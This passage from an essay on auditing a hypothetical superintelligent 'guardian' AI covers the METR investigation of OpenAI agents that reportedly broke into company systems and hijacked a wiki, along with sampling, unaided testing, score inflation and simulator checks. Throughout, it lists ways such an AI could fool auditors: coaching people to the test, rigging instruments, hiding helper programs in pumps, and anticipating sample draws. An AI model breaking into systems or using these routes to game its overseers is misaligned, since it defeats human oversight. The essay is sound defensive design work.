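OpenAI set the dates of the investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the team reviewed came from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the message boards that agents had been using during training since May, and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. It also excluded how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

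In a September letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data from only one week. The office added that researchers had since discovered nearly 20,000 posts. Fortune (2026) reported that the European Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI about a German wiki that the company's agents had hijacked. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, pointed out that inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have trade secrets to protect. According to Common Dreams, legal experts called for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies.

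METR had asked for more access than the team got. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR thought such a team would need: the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. The team received the interviews and most of the transcripts, but not the model mainly responsible or the training data.

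The investigators answer that OpenAI was forthcoming, supplied more data when they asked for it and set a strong precedent by letting outsiders in so early. They took no payment apart from the free computing. They also say they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

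This is a reasonable defence of the authors' honesty, and the public knows more than it would have if the authors had refused the terms. It does not answer the complaint about coverage, since even honest investigators cannot report on weeks they were not allowed to examine. The worry about future invitations also resembles the problem in Gujarat before the reform, when auditors depended on the plants to rehire them. Auditors of the guardian would need the right to choose their own dates and to return without an invitation.

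### What full assurance would demand

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade an audit by how much the auditors have to take on trust. They recommend level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, for advanced AI in general, and want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon. Auditors at level 2 see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. Auditors at levels 3 and 4 assume still less.

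To rule out serious deception, as level 4 requires, auditors would have to show that every document the company handed over was genuine and that it had hidden nothing important, such as a data centre or a training run that no document mentions. Auditors cannot yet achieve levels 3 and 4, for technical and organisational reasons, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and trial audits to develop the missing technologies and procedures. The investigation at OpenAI met both kinds of obstacle. The team had no trustworthy way to read so many transcripts, and its access depended on the company's consent.

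Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive for auditors to see. The experience with GPT-5.6 Sol is a reason for caution, because the auditors could not check the summary against the originals. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as AI systems change, and they want findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. The guardian could change its tutors minutes after the auditors leave, so a finding about its software might lapse before anyone published it. A finding about what residents can do would last longer, because people forget skills over months or years.

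### Instruments that the other side controls

Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades on how to take measurements on somebody else's territory with equipment that neither side fully trusts. If two countries agree to dismantle warheads, inspectors must confirm that each warhead is real, but the host will not let them learn how it works. The usual proposal is an information barrier, a device that measures the object's radiation but shows only a pass or a fail.

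The host must be sure that the device leaks no secrets, and the inspectors must be sure that the host has not fitted a hidden switch that turns a fail into a pass. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that nearly thirty years of research had not produced a device that both sides would accept. Inspectors may want to take the device apart after using it, but that is when the host most wants to keep them away, because the device may still hold secret data.

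Both sides could design the device together, so that neither can add a part without the other seeing the plans. Britain and Norway began such a project in 2007, the first between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. They built two prototypes from commercially available parts and published the circuit diagrams and software. Joint design with the guardian would be less reassuring, because the guardian could propose a circuit whose flaw no human engineer would recognise.

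A second approach relies on random choice. The host supplies ten identical devices, and the inspectors choose one to use and four others to take apart. If the host rigs all ten, the inspectors will find out. If it rigs only two, the chance that the inspectors use a rigged device and take apart only honest ones is

2/10 × 5/9 = 1/9,

or about 11 per cent. The 5/9 is the chance that the other rigged device is among the five that the inspectors leave alone. Rigging any other number gives the host a lower chance of success, and with two rigged devices the inspectors catch it two times in three. But the method assumes that they recognise a rigged device when they take it apart.

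Kütt and Glaser address this by using electronics too simple to conceal a hidden switch. They built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s. Its processor, designed in the 1970s, has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one, and hobbyists have mapped its whole circuit from photographs. It is also implausible that the processor's makers planted a fault to defeat a kind of inspection that nobody had yet designed.

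The device counts 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two or three minutes at a typical rate, and sorts them by energy into twelve bins. It then compares the count in each bin, *M*, with the count from a reference object, *T*, by adding up (*M* − *T*)²/*T* over the twelve bins. A large total means that the objects differ. The device clearly distinguished a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium added, in 150 measurements of each. Kütt and Glaser did not test it on real warheads, and the two sides would still have to agree on a pass mark. They would also need a genuine reference object, which inspectors might get by picking a warhead at random from those mounted on missiles.

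Unlike nuclear inspectors, auditors of the guardian measure things that hold no military secrets, such as a resident's bucket of water, so they can own their instruments outright and take them apart whenever they like. But the guardian may run the factories that make the instruments. Thermometers, mechanical scales and simple meters made before the guardian existed would be valuable for the same reason as the Apple IIe, provided the guardian has not had charge of them since.

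### Drawing a sample the guardian cannot predict

Good instruments help little if the guardian knows where auditors will use them. Suppose the region has 100 towns and the training is hollow in 20 of them. Auditors who visit ten at random have about a 90 per cent chance of reaching at least one hollow town. If the guardian can predict which ten, it can train the people there properly, and the chance falls to zero. People follow habits even when they try to pick at random, so a guardian that has known the auditors for years could probably guess many of their choices.

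Dice are better, but somebody may have weighted them. Three people from different organisations can each roll a number from 0 to 99 in private and seal it in an envelope. They open the envelopes together, add the numbers and keep the last two digits. If the numbers are 37, 82 and 55, the total is 174 and the auditors visit town 74. The result is fair if at least one person rolled honestly and kept the number secret, because the last two digits are then equally likely to be anything from 00 to 99, whatever the other two wrote.

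The order of events matters as much as the dice. To sample lesson records, auditors should proceed as follows:

1. The guardian lodges a fingerprint of the complete, numbered list of records with the witness.
2. The auditors draw numbers in public.
3. The guardian hands over those records at once, and the auditors check them against the fingerprint.

If auditors drew the records to check before the guardian had lodged them, the guardian could alter the chosen ones first. Similarly, if auditors drew a town to visit and then drove three hours to reach it, the guardian would have three hours to prepare. Auditors could instead station teams in many towns and make the draw only when every team is in place.

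The register itself may be incomplete, and a guardian that drops untrained residents from it will look good however fairly auditors sample it. Auditors can check for missing people by working in the opposite direction, as the team at OpenAI did with its 100 messages. They can choose houses from a map, knock on doors and check whether the people who answer are on the register. If 2 per cent of residents are missing from the register, the chance that 200 randomly chosen residents all appear on it is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2 per cent.

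Random sampling finds common faults more reliably than rare ones. Auditors need to examine 299 randomly chosen lessons to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a fault that affects one lesson in a hundred. If the guardian has put a dangerous error into just one of 40,000 lessons, a sample of that size has less than a 1 per cent chance of including it. Auditors should therefore read every lesson on the few tasks that residents must get right, such as disinfecting water, and sample the rest at random.

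## Testing people without the AI

Auditors cannot learn whether residents can disinfect water by reading the lessons on it. They have to give residents an unaided test, withdrawing the guardian and its tools and watching what people do. The guardian may instead offer its logs of millions of successful exercises, but a tutor was on hand during most of them, and several experiments show that success with a tutor present can be a misleading measure of what people can do alone.

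### Good practice, poor exam

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues) describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher went over a topic, pupils practised on set problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam on very similar ones. The school places pupils in classes at random, and the researchers gave each class one of three kinds of help during practice. Some classes had only books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

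| Help during practice | Average practice score (out of 100) | Average exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent and left exam scores almost unchanged. An auditor who saw only the practice scores would conclude that pupils with GPT Tutor had learned more than twice as much as pupils with books, although the two groups had learned about the same amount. Asking the pupils would not have corrected the mistake. Those with GPT Base did not think they had done worse in the exam, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better.

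The researchers concluded that pupils did worse mainly because they asked GPT Base for solutions instead of working through the problems themselves. Its errors were not the main cause, although it gave the right answer only about half the time. A guardian that never made a mistake could therefore do the same harm. The study appeared in *PNAS* in 2025 under the narrower title *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which fits the result for GPT Tutor. The exams came straight after practice, so they did not measure what pupils remembered months later.

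The same can happen to adults. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found that software developers who learned a new programming library with AI help scored 17 per cent lower in an unaided quiz than those who learned it without. Engineer's Codex, a software blog, warns that the study's design limits what can be concluded from this result. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, but with 26 people in each group the true gap could plausibly be from 0.2 to 1.3. According to InfoQ (2026), developers who asked the AI about concepts scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent. The developers chose how to use the AI, so the better programmers may simply have asked better questions.

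AI help can also improve learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly gave some undergraduates access to AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. Those students did better on an unaided test straight afterwards, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The advantage lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. So auditors can't assume that the guardian's records overstate what its pupils can do unaided, or correct those records by a fixed percentage.

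AI help may affect people's persistence as well as their knowledge. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI help improved people's mathematics and reading while they had it, but made them less persistent on later tasks without it. Persistence matters a great deal when, for example, an engineer has to keep trying to restart a pump after several failed attempts.

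To measure how much the guardian's help contributes to people's performance, auditors should give people the same tasks with and without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams without it. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and weight in the grade, so the gap cannot be attributed to AI alone.

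### Doctors who already had the skill

Many of the region's engineers and doctors will have learned their jobs before relying on the guardian. Evidence about whether such people lose their skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the doctor looks.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies the doctors did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. According to the review, different patients, the season or some other trend could explain the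 drop, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI.

A later trial in Norway found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

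| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After the AI was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting point, after adjustment for differences between patients. The trial was too small to rule out some loss of skill. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall in detection rate from 28 to about 23 per cent.

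Pedersen and colleagues suggest a reason for the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients during the months when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. The loss of skill may therefore be temporary. If so, engineers used to the guardian's help might recover their skills by the ninth month of a failure, but not by the first night, when they have to restart the grid without it. Auditors should test some people on the first day after the guardian withdraws and others after several weeks without it.

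### Running an unaided test

The test writers should include some people the guardian did not teach, because those it did teach may omit whatever it left out of their education. They can work on paper in a room without electronics, but a guardian that knows them well might still guess their questions. Leaving part of the test to chance makes guessing less useful. For a test on disinfecting water, the writers could list six water sources, six chemicals, six strengths and six missing pieces of equipment, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 versions. Somebody rolls four dice on the morning of the test to choose the version, so nobody can leak it beforehand. The guardian could still prepare residents for all 1,296 versions, but they would then know how to disinfect water.

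Auditors draw candidates for household skills at random from the whole population, and candidates for specialist skills at random from the engineers or nurses who would have to do the job. Some will not attend. If auditors draw 1,000 residents, 800 attend and 560 pass, the pass rate is 70 per cent among those who attended, but between 56 and 76 per cent among all 1,000, depending on how the absentees would have done. Auditors should publish this range, because the guardian might encourage its weakest pupils to stay at home. They should also pay candidates for passing, since people with nothing to gain may not try.

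In the Turkish school, a teacher and another member of staff sat in each class to stop pupils from opening other programs. To stop the guardian from helping candidates, auditors would need to search them for earpieces and smart glasses, block radio signals to the room and supply all the equipment. They should use each version of the test only once, because the guardian can ask candidates afterwards what was in it. Candidates who sit the test later in the day should wait where messages cannot reach them.

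How long the test lasts depends on the job. Testing whether someone can disinfect a bucket of water takes an hour, but a test of running a treatment works should last at least three days, so that candidates have to hand over between shifts and cope with a fault at night. Auditors should also avoid testing people straight after a course, because what they have just learned may soon fade, as the advantage in the essay experiment did within a week.

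If no instrument can decide whether a candidate has passed, human markers who don't know who taught the candidate can decide, using written rules that auditors set in advance. Bastani and colleagues hired outside markers for a similar reason, since teachers' expectations of their own pupils might have affected the marks. If a job needs a team, auditors should score the team as a whole, because ten good engineers may still fail to agree on who does what.

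### How many people to test

Some tasks allow almost no failures. Suppose the standard requires residents' failure rate at disinfecting water to be below 1 per cent. If their true rate is exactly 1 per cent and attempts are independent, the probability that *n* attempts all succeed is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 299. So after about 300 attempts without a failure, auditors can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. If one attempt fails, they need about 473 attempts in total.

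The guardian could easily supply 10,000 clean attempts, but people who took the same course do not fail independently. If the course never explained that cloudy water needs more chlorine, they will all make the same mistake with cloudy water. By the formula for the effective number of AI judges, a correlation of only 0.05 between pupils' errors makes 10,000 of them worth

10,000 / (1 + 9,999 × 0.05) = 20

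independent pupils. Twenty clean attempts put the failure rate below only 14 per cent. Ten million pupils would still be worth only 20.

Nobody knows the real correlation among the guardian's pupils, and 0.05 may be optimistic, since Kohli measured 0.391 among AI judges. The figure of 20 is also only a rough guide, because the chance of a perfect record depends on how the failures cluster, as it does with panels of AI checkers. The beta-binomial model is a standard way to represent clustered failures. Under this model, 10,000 pupils with an average failure rate of 1 per cent and a correlation of 0.05 have about a 30 per cent chance of all passing. If their failures were independent, the chance would be practically zero.

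Auditors therefore learn more by varying the test than by enlarging it. Testing 300 people with different combinations of water, chemicals and broken equipment tells them much more than testing 10,000 with the same clear river water. Varying the teaching would help too. If all the pupils taught from one curriculum provide no more information than 20 independent pupils would, the region needs at least 15 curricula with unrelated faults to match 300 independent pupils. The guardian could write 15 curricula in a moment, but their faults would probably be related, so human teachers would have to write some of them.

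### When scores rise faster than skill

After a few years of exams, the guardian will know what auditors tend to ask. Scores may then rise more than people's mastery of the subject does, which education researchers call score inflation. They usually detect it by comparing scores on the main test with scores on an audit test, a second test of similar skills that teachers did not prepare pupils for. In the United States, the audit test is often the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which gives mathematics and reading tests to a sample of pupils in every state.

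*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) cites research that found very large score inflation in some states. In Kentucky, gains on the state mathematics test were about four times those on the national assessment. In Texas, gains on the state test were two to six times those on the national assessment. If the national assessment captured all the real learning, inflation made up about three quarters of Kentucky's gain and between half and five sixths of Texas's. The true shares may be smaller, because pupils may have learned things that the state test covers and the national one omits.

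Scores can become inflated without cheating if teachers move time from untested topics to tested ones, a practice Koretz and Béguin call reallocation. Suppose the exam covers the same 20 of the region's 100 critical tasks every year. If residents' success rate rises from 50 to 90 per cent on those tasks and falls from 50 to 45 per cent on the other 80, the exam score rises by 40 points, but the success rate over all 100 tasks rises by only 4 points, from 50 to 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 45 = 54 per cent.

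Teachers may also coach pupils on incidental patterns in the exam. A guide to a Massachusetts test advised pupils to memorise right-angled triangles with sides in the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions on Pythagoras' theorem generally had whole-number answers. A pupil could get full marks that way without being able to apply the theorem to a real roof.

*The Source of Lake Wobegon* (Phelps, 2010) attributes score inflation to poor test security, not to pressure to raise scores. In 1987 John Jacob Cannell, a West Virginia doctor, found that elementary pupils in every American state were scoring "above the national average". School districts bought the tests from publishers and ran them themselves. Staff could read the questions in advance, allow extra time, reuse the same version for years and mark the answers. According to Phelps, only one of the tests had important official consequences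 for pupils, teachers or schools.

This is a serious objection to the view that inflation comes only from rewards and penalties. But administrators could still advertise the gains as evidence of their own performance, as Phelps himself says, and the guardian might also want good results even if nobody penalised it for bad ones. The security he recommends is necessary in any case, but it does not prevent coaching, because a teacher can learn the patterns in an exam from old papers without seeing the next one.

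*Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compares American state tests with the national assessment from 2009 to 2024. Over two years, state scores improved by about 0.05 standard deviations more than national scores, roughly half the gap found in earlier studies of selected states. In the two-year periods since 2015, excluding the pandemic, state scores rose by an average of 0.041 standard deviations while national scores fell by 0.008. Reardon and colleagues do not settle whether the gap reflects score inflation or real progress in what each state teaches.

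Their results also show that a small audit test may be too imprecise to detect inflation in one place. The national assessment typically tests about 1,750 pupils in each state, grade and subject, and its estimate of a state's two-year change has a typical error of 0.046 standard deviations, almost as large as the average gap since 2015. Reardon and colleagues could detect the gap because they pooled 327 pairs of trends. Auditors studying only one region would need about sixteen times as many pupils, from sixteen times as many schools, to cut the error to a quarter.

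Combining both tests reduced the typical error to 0.022. Auditors could similarly keep using the guardian's exam results if they corrected for how much those results had exceeded audit results in the past. This correction relies on the guardian coaching about as much as before, and a guardian that knew about the correction could coach more.

### Audit questions inside the exam

Koretz and Béguin point out other weaknesses of separate audit tests: pupils may not try hard when a test does not count, schools may exclude different pupils from the audit and the main exam, and the two tests usually have different scales. They propose self-monitoring assessments, which put audit questions inside the main exam so that the same pupils answer both kinds of question in one sitting.

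Suppose the region's exam always asks candidates to disinfect clear river water with chlorine tablets. One audit question could give them the same water with liquid bleach, which tests the same knowledge in an unfamiliar form. Another could give them cloudy well water that they must filter first, a skill the exam has never covered. If success on the usual question rises from 60 to 85 per cent in three years, while success on the audit questions rises from 55 to 61, then 19 of the 25 points gained on the exam did not carry over to the audit questions.

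Auditors have to decide when to introduce these questions. If they include them from the first year, they get a clean starting point, but they do not yet know what the guardian will coach, and it sees the questions early. They could prepare several sets at the start and alternate them. If they wait a few years, they can aim the questions at coaching they have observed, and the questions come as a surprise. But by then coaching may have made the familiar questions easier, so auditors cannot tell how hard the new ones are by comparison. Koretz and Béguin propose trying both kinds on people elsewhere who never prepared for the exam. In the region, these could be pupils of human teachers.

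*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) reports the first three trials of the idea, on mathematics tests in three school grades where earlier research had already found inflation. In many comparisons the audit questions worked as expected. The gap between scores on ordinary and audit questions was related to school poverty and to whether pupils had just missed the "proficient" mark the year before, both of which earlier research had linked to test preparation and inflation. Other comparisons found nothing, and the study calls for more work on the design of audit questions.

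Audit questions that sometimes fail to detect coaching by human teachers would fail more often with the guardian, because it could guess many of the questions and coach people on those too. Drawing the questions from a very large set makes this less of a problem, because the guardian would have to teach most of the skill to prepare people for every question.

### Withdrawing the guardian from a region

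Water engineers normally take their exams while the power is on, but in a real failure their pumps would depend on the power engineers, the hospitals would depend on both, and all of them would need food. A withdrawal drill removes the guardian from a whole region for a fixed time and leaves residents to run everything. It can reveal dependencies that nobody had listed, such as a hospital that can no longer order insulin because the guardian handled the orders. It also tests judgement and cooperation, which exams mostly omit.

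In the final phase of the Norwegian trial, the clinics removed the AI, and the same 13 doctors examined 1,521 more patients without it. Six doctors found polyps less often than they had before first using the AI, five found them more often and two about equally often. Three of the inexperienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in this phase, so their results mean very little. The withdrawal was also far milder than the loss of a guardian would be, because the doctors lost only one aid and kept their nurses, electricity and medicines.

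Drills in a region could kill people. A region of two million might have about 50 deaths on an ordinary day. If a 14-day drill raised the death rate by a tenth, it would cause about 70 more. Suppose a real failure would kill 200,000 residents, and fixing the faults that the drill exposed would save a tenth of them. On these invented figures, the drill would on average prevent more deaths than it caused if the chance of a real failure were above 70 / 20,000, or 0.35 per cent. Sharing the lessons with other regions would lower that threshold. But some of the 70 would be children or patients who never agreed to take part, and people who accept the arithmetic may still think it wrong to impose the risk on them.

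Auditors can reduce the danger by starting with one service in one town for an afternoon, and extending the drill only if that goes well. Rescue teams from a neighbouring region could stand by and step in under a rule fixed in advance, such as when a hospital has less than twelve hours of fuel. The guardian should not decide when they step in, because a protective one would stop the drill too early and a hostile one could arrange an emergency. These precautions make the drill less realistic, since residents who know rescue is near may take risks they would not take in a real failure.

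Frequent small withdrawals of the AI may also help people keep their skills. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots minimise autopilot use so they could still fly safely when it failed. The region could similarly run its waterworks by hand one day a month. This would be somewhat less efficient, and staff would only practise handling failures that can happen in a day.

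The guardian could prepare people for the drill just as it could for an exam. If the drill always takes place in spring and begins with a blackout, residents may learn to handle only that situation. The guardian could also leave help behind, such as a program in the pumps that corrects mistakes without anyone noticing, or a warehouse stocked the week before with the right spare parts. Auditors should draw the region, date and first fault by lot, and inspect the pumps and warehouses. They can also add one or two faults that no earlier drill contained, following the idea of audit questions. If residents handle the familiar faults well and the new ones badly, the guardian has probably been preparing them for the drill rather than for real emergencies.

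Auditors have to rely on simulators for catastrophes they cannot stage. They cannot release an engineered virus, withdraw the guardian from the whole world at once, or run a region without it for twelve months to see who survives. They can start a drill with only the fuel and medicines that would remain in the fourth month, which would show how residents ration them, but not how people behave after three months of hunger and bad sleep. A drill in which the guardian quietly leaves also shows little about what would happen if it turned against the region.

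## Checking the simulators

Trainees would practise in a simulator of a year without the guardian, and auditors would use the same simulator to test whether the trainees had learned enough. An error in the simulator would affect both the training and the test, so a trainee who learned the wrong response would get full marks for it.

Engineers who restart the region's grid have to reconnect homes in blocks. Homes that have been dark for hours draw more power than usual, because all their fridges and heaters start at once. Suppose the simulator omits this surge. Trainees can then reconnect 10,000 homes at a time, although the real grid would trip at anything above 4,000. Large blocks are faster, so the students who use them get the highest scores. In a real blackout those students would knock the grid out again, while a slow, nervous classmate who reconnected smaller blocks might succeed.

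### What a simulator has to get right

A simulator has to reproduce how the system behaves, what people would see, hear and feel, and the range of things that can happen.

| What must be right | Example of an error | What trainees wrongly learn |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of the system | The simulated grid omits the surge from homes that have been dark for hours | To reconnect homes in large blocks |
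| Cues that people perceive | A screen names the broken switch, but in a real blackout the screen would be dark | To wait for the screen instead of sending somebody to look |
| Range of events | Every simulated blackout has clear roads and working telephones | To rely on calling out a repair crew |

Negative training teaches a response that works in the simulator but fails or does harm in reality. It can be worse than no training, because an engineer who knows she has never learned the safe block size may look it up, while one who has learned the wrong size has less reason to. A trainee with this habit can still score well in the simulator, and more hours there strengthen the habit.

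### Flight 587

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines flight 587 lost its tail fin and crashed into a residential area of New York. The National Transportation Safety Board's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) attributed the loss to the first officer's use of the rudder. He pushed the pedals fully from side to side after the Airbus A300-600 met turbulence in another airliner's wake. The force on the fin reached about twice the certified limit, but the fin had to be designed to survive only one and a half times that limit.

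The first officer had taken an American Airlines course on recovering from extreme positions in the air. In one simulator exercise, instructors told pilots that they were taking off behind a heavy jet. The simulated aircraft rolled about 10 degrees one way and then more than 90 degrees the other. To make sure it rolled that far, the simulator disabled the roll and rudder controls, without the pilots' knowledge, until the aircraft had tilted 50 degrees or ten seconds had passed.

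The exercise had errors of all three kinds. When pilots of large airliners reported wake turbulence to a voluntary NASA database, they usually estimated a tilt of 30 degrees or less, and never more than 60. The simulated controls did nothing at first, so a pilot might learn to push them as far as they would go and hold them there. The simulator also could not reproduce the sideways forces a pilot feels when a real rudder swings the tail.

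Investigators later had six pilots repeat the exercise. On four of their attempts, the pilots followed set instructions that ranged from partial use of the control wheel with no rudder to full wheel with full rudder. The average maximum tilt was between 104 and 107 degrees for every instruction. Pilots could hardly learn how much rudder to use from an exercise in which their actions made so little difference.

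The NTSB concluded only that the exercise could have misled the first officer. He had overreacted to wake turbulence before, on a flight in 1997, when he pushed the rudder pedals rapidly from side to side and told his captain that the course had taught him to do it. He attended the classroom part of the course in March of that year and the simulator part in November, so the simulator may not have started the habit. The NTSB named both the rudder system's design and elements of the course as contributing factors. Two members voted against a revision that put the rudder design first.

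In May 1997 one of the airline's managers warned that its simulators did not accurately reproduce the aircraft in some of these manoeuvres and were "very likely" to give pilots false confidence. Airbus's chief test pilot warned that simulators were particularly inaccurate when an aircraft was moving partly sideways. The airline replied to outside critics that it did not teach pilots to use the rudder first, and it added warnings to its training video. In a joint letter, Boeing, Airbus and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, objected to the emphasis on the rudder but called the course "excellent". FAA inspectors who observed the course in March 2002, after the crash, found that it matched the approved curriculum. Auditors who only compared the guardian's lessons with its syllabus could also approve flawed training.

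American Airlines disabled its simulator's controls for a sensible reason, since pilots cannot practise recovering from a steep roll if they stop it early. A well-meaning superintelligence could alter a simulator for similar reasons. It might make a pump fail so that trainees can practise repairs, but leave them wrongly believing that something they had just done caused the failure. Auditors should therefore ask for a list of every place where the simulator departs from its own model of the world, and look for any that the list omits.

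### The trim wheel in the 737 MAX simulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had told pilots to bring the nose back up by hand, using a cockpit wheel that adjusts the tail. According to the NZ Herald, the preliminary report on the second crash found that the pilots tried this at high speed and could not overcome MCAS.

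Boeing then admitted that the software in MAX training simulators could not reproduce some flight conditions, including some like those of the crashes. *Boeing acknowledges flaw in 737 MAX simulator software* (2019) reports that the correction improved the simulation of the forces on the wheel. If the simulated wheel turned more easily than a real one, pilots would have learned to rely on a control they might be unable to move in flight. This does not show that the flaw contributed to either crash, because pilots with accurate training might have failed too. Boeing did not disclose when it had learned of the problem or whether it had told regulators.

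Simulators can also show faults that the real equipment doesn't have. The Daily Herald's *Boeing’s defense of 737 Max’s flight control system stands up* describes a session in which the controls behaved so wildly that a Boeing pilot, Forkner, blamed the aircraft. An aerospace engineer who had publicly criticised MCAS concluded that the simulator was at fault, because Forkner was flying at a height and speed at which MCAS would not have acted. But Claims Journal (2019) reported a simulator run in which an FAA pilot found a real flaw in the MAX that airline pilots might not have had time to correct. Auditors who get an alarming result in a simulator therefore need a way to check it against the real equipment before they blame either one.

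### Test pilots who knew what to expect

Even an accurate simulator gives a misleading result if somebody coaches the candidates. In July 2019, FAA test pilots flew a simulator test of whether pilots could react quickly enough when the 737 MAX's software failed. Republican staff of a Senate committee later concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately coached" them, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Boeing inappropriately coached FAA test pilots during review of 737 Max* (2020). A whistleblower alleged that Boeing officials had reminded the pilots to "get right on that pickle switch", which is on the control column and counters the software. The Irish Times' *Boeing ‘inappropriately coached’ pilots in 737 Max test, Senate report finds* adds that the staff accused the FAA and Boeing of fixing the outcome to confirm a long-held assumption about how quickly pilots react.

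The whole investigation drew on more than 50 whistleblowers and over 15,000 pages of documents, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Releases Committee’s FAA Investigation Report* (2020). The German broadcaster DW reported that the FAA said the report contained unsubstantiated allegations. Boeing said it took the findings seriously and would continue to review the report, according to the South China Morning Post's *Boeing inappropriately coached test pilots*. The date of the test is also unclear. A passage quoted in WNYC's *Senate Report Faults FAA And Boeing For Failures In Review* puts it more than a year after the second crash, but July 2019 was only four months after the crash.

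If the allegation is true, the pilots knew which switch to press, so the test did not measure how fast they react without that knowledge, which is what the public needed to know. Besides keeping the guardian out of the room, auditors could record everything anyone tells the candidates. They could also hide two failures among ten otherwise uneventful sessions, so that candidates cannot assume something is about to go wrong.

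### How regulators approve a flight simulator

The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006) explains that, since 1980, American rules have allowed simulators to replace up to 100 per cent of some required pilot training and testing, depending on the simulator's level of approval. The current rules are in Part 60 of the federal aviation regulations.

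Approval involves objective and subjective tests. In an objective test, inspectors repeat a manoeuvre flown in the real aircraft and check that the simulator's response matches the flight data within a set tolerance. If the real aircraft took 4.0 seconds to roll 30 degrees and the tolerance were 10 per cent, the simulator would have to take between 3.6 and 4.4 seconds. In a subjective test, pilots fly a much wider range of normal operations and judge whether the simulator behaves like the aircraft. The NTSB describes repeat evaluations every year, and American Airlines did its own evaluation six months after each one.

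An approved simulator may not meet the latest standard. Under the FAA rules, one approved before 31 May 2016 can generally stay on the standard inspectors first used to evaluate it. This spares airlines the cost of replacing equipment whenever the rules change, but a fault that the old tests could not detect may go unnoticed through many inspections.

The aircraft manufacturer normally supplies the flight data, because it has flown the aircraft with instruments to record them. The FAA may also accept predictions or the output of engineering simulations, and may require more flight tests if the data are inadequate. So some of the reference data for a simulator can come from another simulation, and an error in the manufacturer's understanding of its aircraft could appear in both.

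Manufacturers had supplied no flight data for the extreme positions in the American Airlines course. The FAA therefore could not check whether the simulators reproduced them correctly, and left each airline to judge whether its equipment was suitable. The FAA had done its annual evaluation of the airline's A300 simulator on 7 September 2001, nine weeks before the crash. It set no limits on how far a pilot could tilt the simulated aircraft before the approval ceased to apply. The FAA's later *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* deals with full stalls, in which the wings lose much of their lift, and discusses using the best available data, models that represent a type of aircraft in general, and evaluation by expert pilots.

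The guardian would supply both the simulator and the data. If it reports that the grid's voltage recovers in two seconds and the simulated grid also takes two seconds, auditors have learned only that the simulator matches the guardian's own figure. To get independent data, they could disconnect one street for six hours, with the residents' consent, and measure the surge with their own meters when the power returns. They should also publish the range they have checked. If they have measured surges from blocks of up to 500 homes, a score from an exercise that reconnects 4,000 should carry a warning that it falls outside that range.

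### Events that nobody has recorded

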